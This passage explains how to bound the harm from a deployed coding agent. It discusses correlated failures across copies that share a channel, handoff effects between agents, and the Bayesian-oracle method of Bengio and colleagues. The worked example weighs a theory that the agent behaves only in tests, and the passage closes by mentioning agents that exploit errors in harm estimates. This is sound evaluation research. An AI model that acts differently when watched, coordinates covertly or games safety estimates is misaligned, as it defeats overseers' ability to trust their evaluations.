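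Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of its coding agent at a time. In one batch out of 1,000, a copy discovers a shared channel and 600 copies end up doing harm. The average harm probability is 0.06% per episode. An agent whose failures are independent could have the same average, but here all 600 harmful episodes occur in a single batch.

Testing one copy at a time would never reveal this failure. The company should simulate whole batches instead, but then 3,000 runs would make only three batches. If all three were harmless, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of batches go wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 batches, or 3 million runs. The same problem arises when simulated runs share a scenario, and here the whole fleet is the scenario.

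Simulation error grows too. If a surprise in one copy can spread to all K copies, the company has to treat the fleet as a single run with K × T calls and a cap of K × B. The simulation term per agent is then up to K times as large. For 1,000 copies and a γ of 0.00001, this term, B × K × T × γ, is $2 million per agent, which exceeds the per-agent cap of B, so the bound provides no information.

Testing agents separately can give wrong estimates of harm even when there are only two. When Zhao and colleagues had one agent hand its workspace to another, both broke the policy in 8.5% of the runs. Multiplying their separate rates would have given about 2%. The second agent's harm rate was 17.8% when it started from a clean workspace, but 11.5% after a real handoff. The clean start overestimated the harm here, but it could just as easily underestimate it on other tasks. Starting the second agent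 from a saved copy of the first one's workspace gave an estimate within half a percentage point of the correct rate.

### Considering more than one world

All these problems come from relying on one model of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose considering many models, which they call theories, and acting on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. They designed the method to run alongside an agent and block actions that look too dangerous, but the same reasoning applies to a release decision.

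Each theory has a prior probability and predicts both the data and the chance of harm. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well. The method then works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it.
3. Report the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

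If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported figure never falls below the true chance of harm as data accumulate. The data need not be independent. The proof applies the idea behind Ville's theorem to the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, which doesn't rise on average when that theory generates the data. For δ = 0.05, this means that with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior probability, so step 2 never discards the theory.

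The table applies this to the coding agent, with three invented theories.

| Theory | Prior | Harm in simulator | Harm in deployment | Probability after 3,000 harmless simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is careful | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 98.5% |
| The agent is careless | 9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| The agent behaves only in tests | 1% | 0 | 20% | 1.5% |

For 95% confidence, α has to be just under 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The test eliminates the theory that the agent is careless but keeps the third theory, that it behaves only in tests, which becomes slightly more probable because it predicted the clean record perfectly. The method therefore reports a 20% chance of harm, while a plain average over the theories gives 0.3%. More simulated runs would never lower the 20% bound, but sixteen harmless episodes in real use would lower it to 0.01% by eliminating the third theory, provided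 the agent couldn't tell that those episodes were part of a trial.

The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If the company had left out the third theory and that theory was true, the method would have given 0.01% when the real figure was 20%, and the simulated data would not have revealed the mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing from the list and the data are independent, the probability concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations. Those theories can still be badly wrong about harm. A longer list makes the omission less likely but usually gives each theory a smaller prior probability, so α has to be smaller and more of the pessimistic theories survive.

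A company could use a simple version of the idea without priors by testing its agent in several simulators and reporting the highest upper bound. If one of the simulators is accurate, its bound is valid with 95% confidence, and the highest bound can't be below it. The company doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because only the accurate simulator's bound has to hold. If none of the simulators is accurate, there is no guarantee.

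Bengio and colleagues tried the full method on a small game, designed so that the true theory was among those the method considered. A player repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The method considered 1,024 theories of how the rewards worked, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. With a very small α, the method blocked almost every move, and the player rarely died but earned little. With an α close to 1, it allowed most moves and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of moves that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, an approach that comes with no guarantee.

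For real agents, the set of theories would have to be far larger, and the calculations would have to be approximate. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems, along with the risk that an agent could learn to exploit errors in the estimate of harm.
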